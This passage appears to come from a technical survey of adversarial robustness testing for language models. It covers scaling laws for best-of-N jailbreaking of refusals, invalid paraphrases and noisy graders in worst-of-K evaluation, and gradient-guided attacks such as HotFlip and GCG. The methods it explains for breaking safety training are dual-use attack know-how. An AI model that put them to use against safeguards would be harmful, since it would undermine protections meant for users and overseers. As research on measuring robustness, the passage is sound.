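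For a whole number $a$, the ratio $\Gamma(a+b+N)/\Gamma(b+N)$ is a product of $a$ factors that are all close to $N$ when $N$ is large, so it grows like $N^a$. The same growth rate holds when $a$ is a fraction. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive this law in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Intuitively, the inputs that survive $N$ tries are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/N$, and the Beta distribution places a share proportional to $N^{-a}$ in that range.

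Take $a=0.5$ and $b=4.5$, so that the average failure probability is $a/(a+b)=10\%$. The constant is $\Gamma(5)/\Gamma(4.5)=2.06$.

| Tries $N$ | Unbroken if every input has $p=10\%$ | Unbroken under the Beta model | Approximation $2.06\,N^{-0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | useless (over 100%) |
| 10 | 35% | 55% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 20% | 21% |
| 1,000 | about $10^{-44}$% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

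Both populations have the same failure rate on the first rewording. After 100 rewordings, almost none of the inputs in one population have avoided failure, compared with a fifth in the other, and most of that fifth will fail on later rewordings.

Distributions of $p$ other than the Beta can also produce a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows $N^{-a}$ for large $N$ exactly when the density of $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{a-1}$. They tested this partly on ordinary mathematics problems, giving a model many attempts at each one, so that solving a problem corresponds to failure here. Each problem's curve fell exponentially, while the average over problems followed a power law.

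The Beta model also fits the Llama-2-70B-chat curve well. If each answer either wins or loses, the average worst score is the share of requests on which Llama wins with every wording. Fitting the first two points of the curve then gives $a\approx0.46$ and $b\approx0.19$. The fitted Beta model predicts 9.43 for eleven wordings, against a measured 9.38, and stays within 0.35 points of the measurements in between. For 100 wordings, it predicts about 3.4. This is a long extrapolation for one old language model, and real win rates are not all-or-nothing, but it suggests that the curve had not levelled off by eleven wordings. The FinBERT curve had also not clearly flattened by K = 25.

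However, the Beta model has no place for an input that never breaks. If the model's answers are not random, $p$ is the share of the generator's output that it gets wrong, and $p$ is exactly zero when the model is robust on everything the generator can produce. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share $\rho$ of unbreakable inputs:

$$S(N)\approx\rho+(1-\rho)\,\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

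A test that uses rewordings is meant to find $\rho$, the robust accuracy against that generator, but $\rho$ is the hardest part of the curve to measure. An input with $p=0.0001$ survives 100 tries 99% of the time, so 100 tries usually cannot distinguish it from an input that the generator never breaks.

### Extrapolating from 100 tries to 1,000

Feng and colleagues tested whether the law can predict large searches from small ones. Their method, SABER, concerns requests that a model should refuse, and a try counts as a failure of the model if it complies. They used 159 requests in twelve setups, which combined three ways of varying a request, two models and two automatic judges. For each setup they fitted the Beta distribution to 100 tries per request and then projected the unbroken share forward:

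$$S(N)\approx S(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

In the numerical example above, this turns 20.2% at $n=100$ into 6.4% at $N=1{,}000$, very close to the true 6.5%.

On the real data, the predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve errors in its results table average 1.66. A naive method was off by 12.04 points. It treats each request's observed failure rate as exact, so it predicts that a request with no failures in 100 tries will never fail.

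An error of 1.66 points is small compared with the share of requests that broke, which was usually above 85%, but less so compared with the share that survived. In the setup with the largest error, SABER predicted that 17.5% of requests would remain unbroken after 1,000 tries, about one and a half times the actual 11.4%. Feng and colleagues say the remaining errors tend to overestimate this share, so robust accuracy extrapolated this way will probably be too high.

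The fitted exponent $a$ ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. Ten times as many tries would remove 29% of the survivors at the lowest exponent and 96% at the highest, so no single K is adequate everywhere. Comparisons made at a small K can reverse at a larger one. For example, one way of varying the requests caused fewer failures than another on the first try but more from the fifteenth try on.

Nine of the twelve setups passed a goodness-of-fit test. Feng and colleagues suspect that the other three had too many requests that broke almost always or almost never. The same problem was worse in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), where some inputs broke on nearly every try and many never broke in 100 tries. No single Beta distribution could match this pattern, so the paper added a separate group of unbreakable inputs. Its curves were still rising at 100 tries.

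A second complication is that the curve can change from a power law to something faster. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive the more general form

$$S(N)\approx c\,e^{-\mu N}N^{-\nu}$$

The shape of the decline depends on the most robust inputs. If some inputs have $p$ arbitrarily close to zero, then $\mu=0$ and the power law remains. If every input has at least some minimum chance of failing, the exponential factor eventually dominates. With a minimum of 1%, that factor is 0.37 after 100 tries and 0.00004 after 1,000. Halder and colleagues saw the faster decline when they applied strong manipulation to a weaker model, while a stronger model followed the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues give the same explanation for an earlier exception, Llama 3 8B. It failed on every request in that data set within the budget, so the hard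 cases that produce a power law were missing.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) doubts that the exponent is fixed. In Biroli's model, inputs with very small $p$ are rarer than any power law implies, so the curve keeps getting steeper. In data from a small Qwen model, the local exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. Biroli fitted the new law and the Beta law to the first 100 tries on two such models and extrapolated to 10,000. The new law's predictions of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta law's by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. A rising exponent would also explain why SABER tends to predict too many survivors. However, most of these tests added random noise to embeddings instead of changing the text, so it is unclear how far the result applies to paraphrases.

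Biroli also thinks that the exponential decline may come from the size of the data set. Any finite set of inputs has one that is hardest to break, and once all the others have broken, the curve follows that input's exponential decline. As this explanation predicts, the change to exponential decline came later in larger random subsets of the 400 requests. The explanation is compatible with the formula of Halder and colleagues, since the hardest input in a finite set determines the minimum chance of failure.

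Testing more inputs helps more than using a very large $N$ on a few. If 6.5% of 159 inputs survive, the end of the curve depends on only about ten inputs. Feng and colleagues calculated how best to divide a fixed budget of 10,000 tries when $a=0.4$ and $b=4$. The estimate of $a$ was most precise with about ten tries on each of 1,000 inputs.

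## Errors from invalid rewordings, narrow generators and noisy scores

A larger K finds more failures, including false ones. A rewording can get the highest loss because it changed the right answer, or because the scoring was inaccurate. A larger K can't reveal failures on wordings the generator never produces.

### Rewordings that change the right answer

Ivgi and Berant found that TextFooler had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in "it proves quite compelling as an intense, brooding character study" but kept the label "positive". A model that classifies the new sentence correctly will output "negative", which the tester will count as an error. The more probability the model assigns to "negative", the higher its loss on the old label. Selecting the rewording with the highest loss therefore tends to pick invalid ones, even when they are rare.

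How often a rewording is invalid depends heavily on the generator. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, researchers read 50 paraphrases by each of three models and judged 96% of GPT-OSS 20B's equivalent to the original, 78% of Qwen3 4B's and 62% of Gemma 3 27B's. At these rates, ten independent paraphrases would include at least one invalid one 34% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B, 92% for Qwen3 4B and 99% for Gemma 3 27B.

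Ivgi and Berant built a stricter set of word swaps and checked it on people. They took 100 texts each from SST-2 and BoolQ and 50 from IMDB, and made two altered versions of each text, one at random and one with their guided search. Twenty-five graduate students then did the classifier's task. Two students answered each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same text. Their accuracy in percent was:

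| Dataset | Original | Random version | Searched version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| IMDB | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 91.5 | 83.5 |

The random versions were about as easy as the originals. The searched versions came from the same set of allowed swaps but were slightly harder, as one would expect if the search tends to pick the less valid ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap between original and searched versions is 11 answers out of 200 on BoolQ and 2 out of 100 on IMDB, which could be chance. The same search lowered an ordinary model's accuracy on BoolQ by far more, from 84.5% to 50.2%, so most of the model's errors were probably real mistakes.

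With looser rules for rewording, most of the errors found can be false. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) let a masked language model propose replacement words and also allowed deletions. On a fact-checking task, their search changed every label the classifier gave. For the model used in most of the human check, an automatic measure of meaning preservation scored the altered texts 0.84 out of 1. But human raters judged that only 7% of the sampled texts kept the meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.

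*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) therefore reports a second success rate, which counts only the altered texts that human annotators accept. This check takes little work for worst-of-K, because people read only one candidate per text, whatever the value of K. But if they reject that candidate, the next-worst one may be a valid failure, so a tester who drops the rejected cases will make the model look more robust than it is.

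### Filters and what they miss

Ivgi and Berant allow a swap only if it keeps the same part of speech and does not raise the text's perplexity under GPT-2, an early language model, by more than 25%. The embeddings of the 15 words around the swap, taken before and after it, must also have a similarity of at least 0.7. On BoolQ, they leave the question's content words unchanged wherever those words appear in the passage.

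"Compelling" and "unconvincing" are both adjectives that fit the sentence, so the filters on part of speech and perplexity would probably allow the swap. The remaining filter, embedding similarity, is poor at detecting opposites. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed filter that was meant to flag a rewritten instruction if its similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 edits that broke the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. A different threshold would not have helped much, because the broken edits scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99.

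Reversing a sentence's meaning may take one word, while a faithful rewrite can replace nearly all of them. In Frias's test sentences, word overlap with the original was about 72% for reversals and 6% for full rewrites that kept the meaning. In a similar example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.98, while harmlessly adding "very well" gave 0.96. A stricter similarity threshold can therefore remove good paraphrases and keep reversals, which worst-of-K will then select.

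Frias also tried two more complex filters, one that took word overlap into account and one that used an entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. Both looked useful on the first set of texts but did little better than chance on a separately written set. These sets were small, and a single annotator labelled them. The best embedding models could distinguish reversals from paraphrases fairly well when word overlap was equal, so their embeddings contain some information about the difference, but a single threshold does not extract it.

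A language model can judge meaning more flexibly. Romanou and colleagues found 94% agreement between their judge and human annotators on whether a rewording kept the meaning. But nearly all their rewordings were valid, so a judge that accepted everything would also have agreed with people most of the time. On a five-point scale, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's was only 0.45.

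Judges also need precise instructions. *SPARTA* (2025) found the usual definition of a paraphrase too broad for a judge to apply reliably, so it rewrote the instructions and accepted only candidates with the top score. In short technical texts, changing one word can change the meaning. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) mentions a rewording that replaced "standard deviation" with "variance measure", which is a different quantity.

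In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate whether altered texts kept their meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. When the researchers tightened TextFooler's filters to match human judgment, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Many of the lost successes must have been invalid, but these results don't show how many were valid.

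Ivgi and Berant accept that they over-constrained their set, since their aim was to compare training methods. Their guided search made an ordinary model misclassify about 47% of the IMDB reviews it had originally classified correctly. The success rate was close to 100% with TextFooler's looser set, which also had no limit on the number of changed words or model runs. Ivgi and Berant's perplexity filter also removes unusual phrasing that real users might write and that models may handle badly.

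Searches are only comparable if they use the same filter for invalid rewordings. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than the genetic attack, but Morris and colleagues found that this came from TextFooler's looser filter. With the same filter, the genetic attack's search was more successful.

### Wordings the generator never produces

A paraphrasing model asked for clear, polite English will rarely make typos or use odd formatting, and will almost never add a string of meaningless tokens. Typos and spacing changes hurt Claude Opus 4.5 far more than paraphrases did, so a test with only paraphrases would have missed most of the problem.

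No single kind of change is the most damaging for every model. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) tested three open-weight models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that word swaps generally did more damage than character edits. Some of that difference may have arisen because the swaps could also change the meaning.

The simplest remedy is to divide the K draws among several generators. Suppose a model gets every paraphrase of a question right but fails on 20% of the versions with typos. No number of paraphrases will reveal a failure, but five paraphrases and five typo versions will reveal one 67% of the time. However, each generator gets fewer draws, and someone still has to think of the kinds of wording to include.

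### Generators trained to cause errors

A developer can also train a generator to produce damaging paraphrases more often. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, trained a paraphrasing model by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high reward more likely. Their reward was

$$0.5\,(1-p) + 0.5\,m$$

where $p$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label and $m$ measures whether the original and the paraphrase each entail the other. Because the terms add up, the generator can trade meaning for damage. A faithful paraphrase that does no harm ($p=1$, $m=1$) earns 0.5, and so does an invalid one that completely fools the classifier ($p=0$, $m=0$). Kassem and Saad later discard paraphrases with $m$ below 0.5, but the reward itself doesn't rule them out.

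*Hallucination-R1*, from September 2026, closes this gap with a hard gate. It trains small paraphrasing models, the larger of which starts from Qwen2.5-3B, on about 7,000 factual questions that another copy of Qwen2.5-3B answers correctly. For each question, the generator writes a group of paraphrases. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judges whether each one keeps the meaning, and whether the answering model still gets the question right. The reward is

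$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + D + H & \text{if the meaning is kept and the answer is wrong or inexact} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $D$ runs from 0 to 1 and ranks how different a paraphrase is from the others in its group. $H$ is 1 for an inexact answer, such as a broader category, and 2 for a wrong one. An invalid paraphrase gets no reward, even if it causes a wrong answer. Few paraphrases would get any reward at first, so training begins with a stage that rewards only preserving meaning and variety.

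The test used questions that the answering model got right in their original wording. It counted a failure only if the judge accepted the paraphrase and the new answer was wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B answering questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the results in percent were:

| Generator | Paraphrases judged faithful | Questions failed with one paraphrase | Questions failed with any of five |
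|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 64.7 | 30.3 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 | 38.4 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.2 | 41.8 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.7 | 50.8 | 84.5 |
| Hallucination-R1 (3B), first stage only | 80.4 | 38.7 | 75.9 |
| Hallucination-R1 (3B), full training | 87.5 | 45.5 | 85.8 |

Training clearly improved the 3B model, which went from 30.3% to 45.5% with one paraphrase. Most of this gain seems to come from keeping the meaning more often. Dividing the failures by the share of faithful paraphrases gives about 47% before training and 52% after, so a faithful paraphrase became only slightly more damaging. (This is approximate, because the share of faithful paraphrases covers all questions, not just those answered correctly at first.)

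With one paraphrase, DeepSeek-V3 did better than the trained generator, Hallucination-R1, without any special training. With five, Hallucination-R1 was ahead by only 4 questions out of 323. All the generators, trained or not, were asked for phrasing that would expose weaknesses, so a tester with access to a strong model may get similar results from a good prompt. However, DeepSeek-V3 was also the judge, and may have scored its own paraphrases too leniently.

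The failures also occurred with other answering models. On SimpleQuestions questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly, one Hallucination-R1 paraphrase caused an error 9.9% of the time, and the worst of five did so 26.0% of the time. No other generator was tested on GPT-5, so it is unclear how much Hallucination-R1's special training contributed.

A generator trained against a judge may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Human annotators accepted 83% of a sample of 100 paraphrases, close to the 87.5% of the full set that the judge accepted. But the paper doesn't give a separate figure for the paraphrases that caused errors, which are the most likely to be invalid.

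Worst-of-K sampling can also be used to train the generator. Dubrovsky and colleagues sample many paraphrases, score them, and train the generator to prefer the highest-scoring ones to the lowest-scoring ones. They want to degrade only one chosen model's answers, so they also give higher scores to paraphrases that leave other models' answers unchanged.

*Hallucination-R1* also reports a fine-tuning test. It trained Qwen3-8B on accepted Hallucination-R1 paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, each paired with the right answer, then gave it new questions in up to eight paraphrases each. The table shows accuracy before and after in percent:

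| Who wrote the test paraphrases | Right on all paraphrases | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | 6.1 → 16.9 | 38.3 → 35.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7 → 18.3 | 42.0 → 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3 → 18.7 | 41.2 → 35.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8 → 19.1 | 40.8 → 35.9 |

The model became more consistent, no matter who wrote the paraphrases. On PopQA, a different set of factual questions, accuracy on all paraphrases rose by 3 to 5 points. The drop in the last column suggests that the model did not simply learn more facts. But the test had no control model trained on ordinary paraphrases or on the original questions, so it does not show that training on damaging paraphrases works better than training on either of those.

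### Why the worst of several noisy scores is too high

Suppose ten rewordings all have a true loss of 1.0, and each measurement adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected worst score is 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.54 = 1.31, even though all ten are equally bad. With 1,000 rewordings, it rises to 1.65. Such noise can come from sampled answers, inconsistent graders, or trying a prompt wording on only a few questions.

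Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out the bias when the candidates also differ in truth. They study systems that keep the best-scoring rewrite of an instruction, but the same mathematics applies to the worst. If the true values are normal with standard deviation $s$ and the noise has standard deviation $e$, the selected candidate's score overstates its true value by an average of

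$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,a_K$$

where $a_K$ is again the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. (Noise that all the candidates share, for example from an unusually hard set of questions, does not affect which one is selected.)

With an average loss of 1.0, $s = e = 0.2$ and K = 10, the worst score averages 1.44, but the selected rewording's true loss averages 1.22. The loss of the truly worst rewording averages 1.31. So noise exaggerates the score and makes the tester pick the wrong rewording.

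Hu and Tang measured this effect in systems that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and used the same questions each time to choose between versions. The final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on unused questions when the systems used 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when they used 256.

The tester can correct this by scoring the chosen rewording again on fresh samples. The new noise didn't affect the selection, so it averages out to zero. In the first example above, the new score averages 1.0 instead of 1.31. Re-scoring takes little work because it involves only one rewording. Averaging 16 fresh scores reduces the noise from 0.2 to 0.05.

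But re-scoring cannot recover a worse rewording that the first round missed. In the second example, re-scoring gives 1.22 on average, still below the true worst of 1.31. A single new estimate can also be far off. Hu and Tang found that re-scoring on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. If a tester re-scores several candidates and again reports the worst, some of the bias returns.

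A tester with few questions can use each one for both selecting and scoring rewordings, but in different rounds. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split the questions in two, use one part to weight the candidate prompts and the other to score them, and average the results. Their main experiments use weights proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, with scores between 0 and 1. A prompt with 80% accuracy then gets only 1.22 times the weight of one with 60%, so the result is close to a plain average. Measuring the worst case this way would require weights concentrated on the lowest-scoring prompts.

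Repeated runs of the original wording give a baseline for how much scores vary from noise alone. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, did this on 30 papers. For the score for how many critical flaws a review finds, the rank correlation between two runs of the same prompts was 0.68. For two reworded versions it was 0.70 and 0.76, so rewording had no visible effect beyond noise. The matching baseline for worst-of-K is the worst score from K runs of the original wording.

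Fresh samples don't remove errors that the grader makes consistently. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the models' apparent sensitivity to the prompt came from the scoring. Rigid answer matching, for example, marked correct answers as wrong when they used different words. The differences between templates shrank substantially when a language model did the grading.

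Those graders also make mistakes, and a larger K makes it more likely that at least one correct answer is marked wrong. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of correct answers at random, a perfect model will appear to fail 18% of texts at K = 10 and 87% at K = 100. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic graders with human labels on attacks against models' safety training. In one comparison, the method that sampled many candidates and kept the highest-scoring one looked strongest but was weakest after correcting for false positives. The paper recommends collecting several positives per case instead of stopping at the first. This helps less if the grader makes the same mistake each time, and combining several graders did not solve the problem.

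### Mislabelled copies in training

Invalid rewordings do more harm in training, because the developer updates the model on the wrong label. If 5% of the copies have changed meaning, random augmentation uses a wrong label in 5% of updates. With worst-of-K, a model that reads the changed text correctly will have its highest loss on an invalid copy, so worst-of-K selects an invalid copy from nearly every pool that contains one. The share of bad updates can then reach 19% at K = 4 and 40% at K = 10. A model that is better at recognizing these changes in meaning is trained more often to ignore them.

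Random noise in the scores is less serious here. It makes the choice of copy more random, which brings the method closer to random augmentation, but the labels stay correct.

Developers can use stricter filters than testers. If a filter removes some valid rewordings, a developer loses a few useful examples, but a tester would miss real failures. Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's original output lowered the model's accuracy, while training on the output of the strictly filtered version did not.

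Mixing in unaltered texts also limits the damage. Ivgi and Berant fill half of each training batch with originals, which would cut the 40% in the example to 20%. Spreading the update over several copies, as Yi and colleagues do, gives an invalid copy less weight. A developer could also discard copies with an unusually high loss, but that would also remove the valid rewordings that raise the loss most.

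## How gradient-guided attacks choose words

Gradient-guided attacks need the model's weights, and following the gradient directly leads to embeddings that match no word. Some attacks therefore use the gradient only to rank swaps between real words. Others search over word probabilities and sample a text at the end. Some training methods don't require real text and shift the embeddings directly.

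### Scoring every swap with one gradient

Suppose an attacker wants to replace the word $a$ with the word $b$. Let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be their embeddings, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. If the loss follows a nearly straight line from one word to the other, then

$$L(b) - L(a) \approx g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this way of choosing swaps. It represents each token as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the token's own place and a 0 everywhere else. Replacing $a$ with $b$ changes the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1, so the estimated rise in loss is the gradient's entry for $b$ minus its entry for $a$. Multiplying the list by the embedding table gives the token's embedding, so by the chain rule this difference equals the dot product above.

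One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to score every swap at every position. How much computation this saves depends on the number of possible swaps. Under Ivgi and Berant's rules, an average IMDB review has about 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, which makes about 350 single swaps, few enough for a tester to try them all. But if any token may replace any other, a 20-token passage allows about a million single swaps with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, and using the gradient saves much more computation.

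In the earlier example, each of 97 words in a review has one synonym, and each choice raises or lowers the loss by one unit regardless of the others. If the loss also changes linearly between each word and its synonym, the gradient's estimate is exact. An attacker can then identify all 97 damaging choices from a single gradient and reach the worst case, using as much compute as three forward passes. The worst of 1,000 random versions achieved only about a third of that rise in loss.

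The gradient can also be useless when the harm requires several swaps together. In the earlier example with six such swaps, the gradient at the original text can be zero for all six, so an attacker following it has no reason to try them. Ten random draws still have about a 15% chance of finding the combination.

The gradient changes after each swap, so an attacker who wants to make several has to recompute it. HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising altered texts at each step and extends all of them. It ranks the texts by the sum of their estimated increases in loss, so errors in the estimates can add up.

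Ebrahimi and colleagues first tried this on a news classifier that reads text character by character. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles. It was far more effective than random character changes. People classified the altered articles correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the originals, so most of the classifier's errors were probably genuine.

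The attack did much worse with word swaps. It could replace a word only with one of the same part of speech and a similar embedding, and it could not replace common function words. A gradient cannot help much when few of the permitted swaps cause errors. The attack found errors on only 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those the classifier had got right, using one or two swaps each.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) still uses the estimate to pick token swaps that make one model's written reasoning less useful for training another.

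### A toy example in two dimensions

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, and shifting the embedding of "cafe" by $(u, v)$ raises the loss by

$$0.4u + 0.2v - 0.1u^2 + 0.1v^2$$

The gradient at "cafe" is (0.4, 0.2), so the straight-line estimate keeps the first two terms and ignores the squares. With made-up positions for four replacements:

| Replacement | Shift from "cafe" | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise |
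|---|---|---|---|
| eatery | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| bistro | (3, 0) | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| cafeteria | (1, 2) | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| diner | (0, −5) | −1.0 | 1.5 |

An attacker who relies on the estimate alone picks "bistro" and raises the loss by only 0.3. An attacker who runs the model on the two words with the highest estimates finds "cafeteria" and raises it by 1.1. Neither finds "diner", the most damaging word, because the estimate wrongly predicts it will lower the loss. "Diner" is also the furthest from "cafe", and the straight-line estimate generally becomes less reliable with distance.

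Two different words chosen at random would gain 1.17 on average, slightly more than the shortlist. Random choice does better here only because the example puts the worst word where the gradient is misleading, but the example still shows that a gradient doesn't guarantee an advantage over random draws.

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, measured the error on a real search model that ranks passages by comparing embeddings. When they checked swaps against the actual loss, the swap ranked first by the gradient was the best one 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. That is far better than chance with tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, but a poor basis for picking a single swap. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari saw the same weakness with whole paraphrases.

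### GCG as repeated worst-of-B

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, corrects the estimate by running the model on a shortlist. The idea is older: *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes an attack by Wallace and colleagues that also made a shortlist from the gradient and then checked each swap's actual loss. Each step of GCG works like this:

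1. Compute the gradient at the current text.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the best estimates.
3. Draw $B$ random swaps from the shortlists, each changing one token.
4. Run the model on all $B$ altered texts, keep the best one and start the next step from it.

Attackers usually run GCG to make a model more likely to produce a chosen output, so they keep the text with the lowest loss on that output. Someone looking for a damaging rewording would instead keep the text with the highest loss on the correct label.

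The last two steps are worst-of-K with K = B. The generator replaces one token in the current text with a random entry from the shortlist. The gradient affects only which swaps are on the shortlist, not how the winner is chosen.

The quantile formula shows how much the shortlist helps. Let $p$ be the share of harmful swaps among all single swaps and $r$ their share on the shortlist. If $p$ is 0.1% and $r$ is 1%, a batch of 256 swaps contains a harmful one 23% of the time without the shortlist and 92% with it. A shortlist that makes harmful swaps ten times as common helps about as much as drawing ten times as many swaps. If the gradient contained no information, $r$ would equal $p$, and each step would pick the worst of 256 random one-token changes.

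Most of GCG's computation goes into scoring B candidate swaps and picking the worst. *Talking Nonsense* (2024), which studied how models process meaningless text, optimised 20 tokens with $k = B = 256$ for 1,000 steps. Each step scored 256 of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps. Computing the gradient takes the equivalent of three forward passes, so scoring the swaps accounted for about 99% of the computation.

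The attack chooses among candidates by their exact loss, so the gradient can be quite inaccurate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) skips the backward pass and predicts the gradient from the model's internal state during a forward pass. This could save only about 1% of the computation at a batch size of 256, but it would save more with small batches.

GCG differs from ordinary worst-of-K mainly in that it builds each batch on the previous winner and recomputes the shortlist, whereas ordinary worst-of-K draws every candidate from the same generator. Small gains can therefore add up over many steps, which is not possible in a single batch. But because each batch depends on the one before, the simple quantile guarantee no longer holds for the search as a whole.

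### How noisy the shortlist is

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested GCG on the harmless problem of finding the text that most strongly activates a given feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model. A feature is a direction in the model's internal representation that may correspond to a concept. They took texts from earlier GCG runs, drew new swaps from a shortlist of 1,024 tokens, and recorded the gradient rank of each swap that improved the result.

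The helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the shortlist, though the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. When the researchers drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, helpful ones were more common at the better ranks. The gradient is therefore useful for making a shortlist but poor for ordering it, which supports drawing from the shortlist at random, as GCG does. The gradient also systematically ranked some useful tokens too low, mostly punctuation and formatting.

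An attack's success also depends on where it looks for swaps. The version of HotFlip that Su and colleagues examined picks one random position and tests 150 replacements there. If none helps, it may pick the same position again and repeat the same tests. Their method also tests 150 replacements, but takes the top five at each of 30 positions and moves on to the next five if none helps. Against one search system, this raised the attack's success rate by 15 and 17 percentage points on two datasets.

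Greedy selection can also get stuck at a text that no single swap improves. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text. Fluent starting texts gave better results than random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

These results don't show how close GCG came to the best possible text, because nobody knew what that was. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) tested GCG on a task with a known best answer, which was to recover short random inputs from a small model's output probabilities. GCG found the exact input only 11.8% of the time.

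### Readable text and whole words

GCG usually chooses from the whole vocabulary, so its results tend to be gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words. Such text can show that a model is fragile, but it is not a rewording. Cardoso and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text, but stronger penalties made the search less successful, and a moderate one did not make the results easier for people to interpret.

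A tester who wants real rewordings has to restrict the shortlist to permitted swaps, such as those in a synonym table. This prevents gibberish but removes much of the gradient's advantage, because the table may leave only a few hundred swaps, which the tester can check directly.

Gradient-guided attacks also have difficulty replacing a word with one that has a different number of tokens. A tokenizer might encode "cafe" as one token and "eatery" as two. Replacing one with the other changes the length of the text and moves every later token, but the formula above compares only single embeddings at a fixed position. An attack that swaps tokens one for one can't make this replacement. Worst-of-K can, because it produces the complete text before the model tokenizes it.

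*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) works around the limit by splitting a vulnerable word into several tokens and replacing one of them. This gives the attacker more options, but the paper uses it to change spellings, and it penalizes changes in appearance and length. The method doesn't help replace a word with a synonym of a different length.

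### Searching over probabilities and then sampling text

A search that allows blends of words can use the gradient for more than a shortlist. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach with GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack), which looks for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single damaging text.

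For each position $i$ and each token $j$ in the vocabulary, the attack stores a number $\Theta_{ij}$. Applying the softmax function to row $i$ turns it into probabilities $\pi_{ij}$ that add up to one. The model can't read probabilities, but it can read the average embedding that they define:

$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_j \pi_{ij}\, e_j$$

This average changes smoothly with $\Theta$, so the attacker can follow the gradient. When one token has all the probability, the average is that token's embedding.

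But a blend can raise the loss more than any of its words. In the toy example, a blend of one third "cafe" and two thirds "bistro" raises the loss by 0.4, but it lies at (2, 0), a point that no real text can reach. Sampling a word from these probabilities gives "cafe" a third of the time, which doesn't raise the loss, and otherwise "bistro", which raises it by 0.3.

GBDA reduces this problem by adding random noise during the search. A standard result is that adding independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to each $\Theta_{ij}$ and taking the largest gives a token sampled with exactly the probabilities $\pi_{ij}$. Taking the largest has no useful gradient, so GBDA uses a softmax instead:

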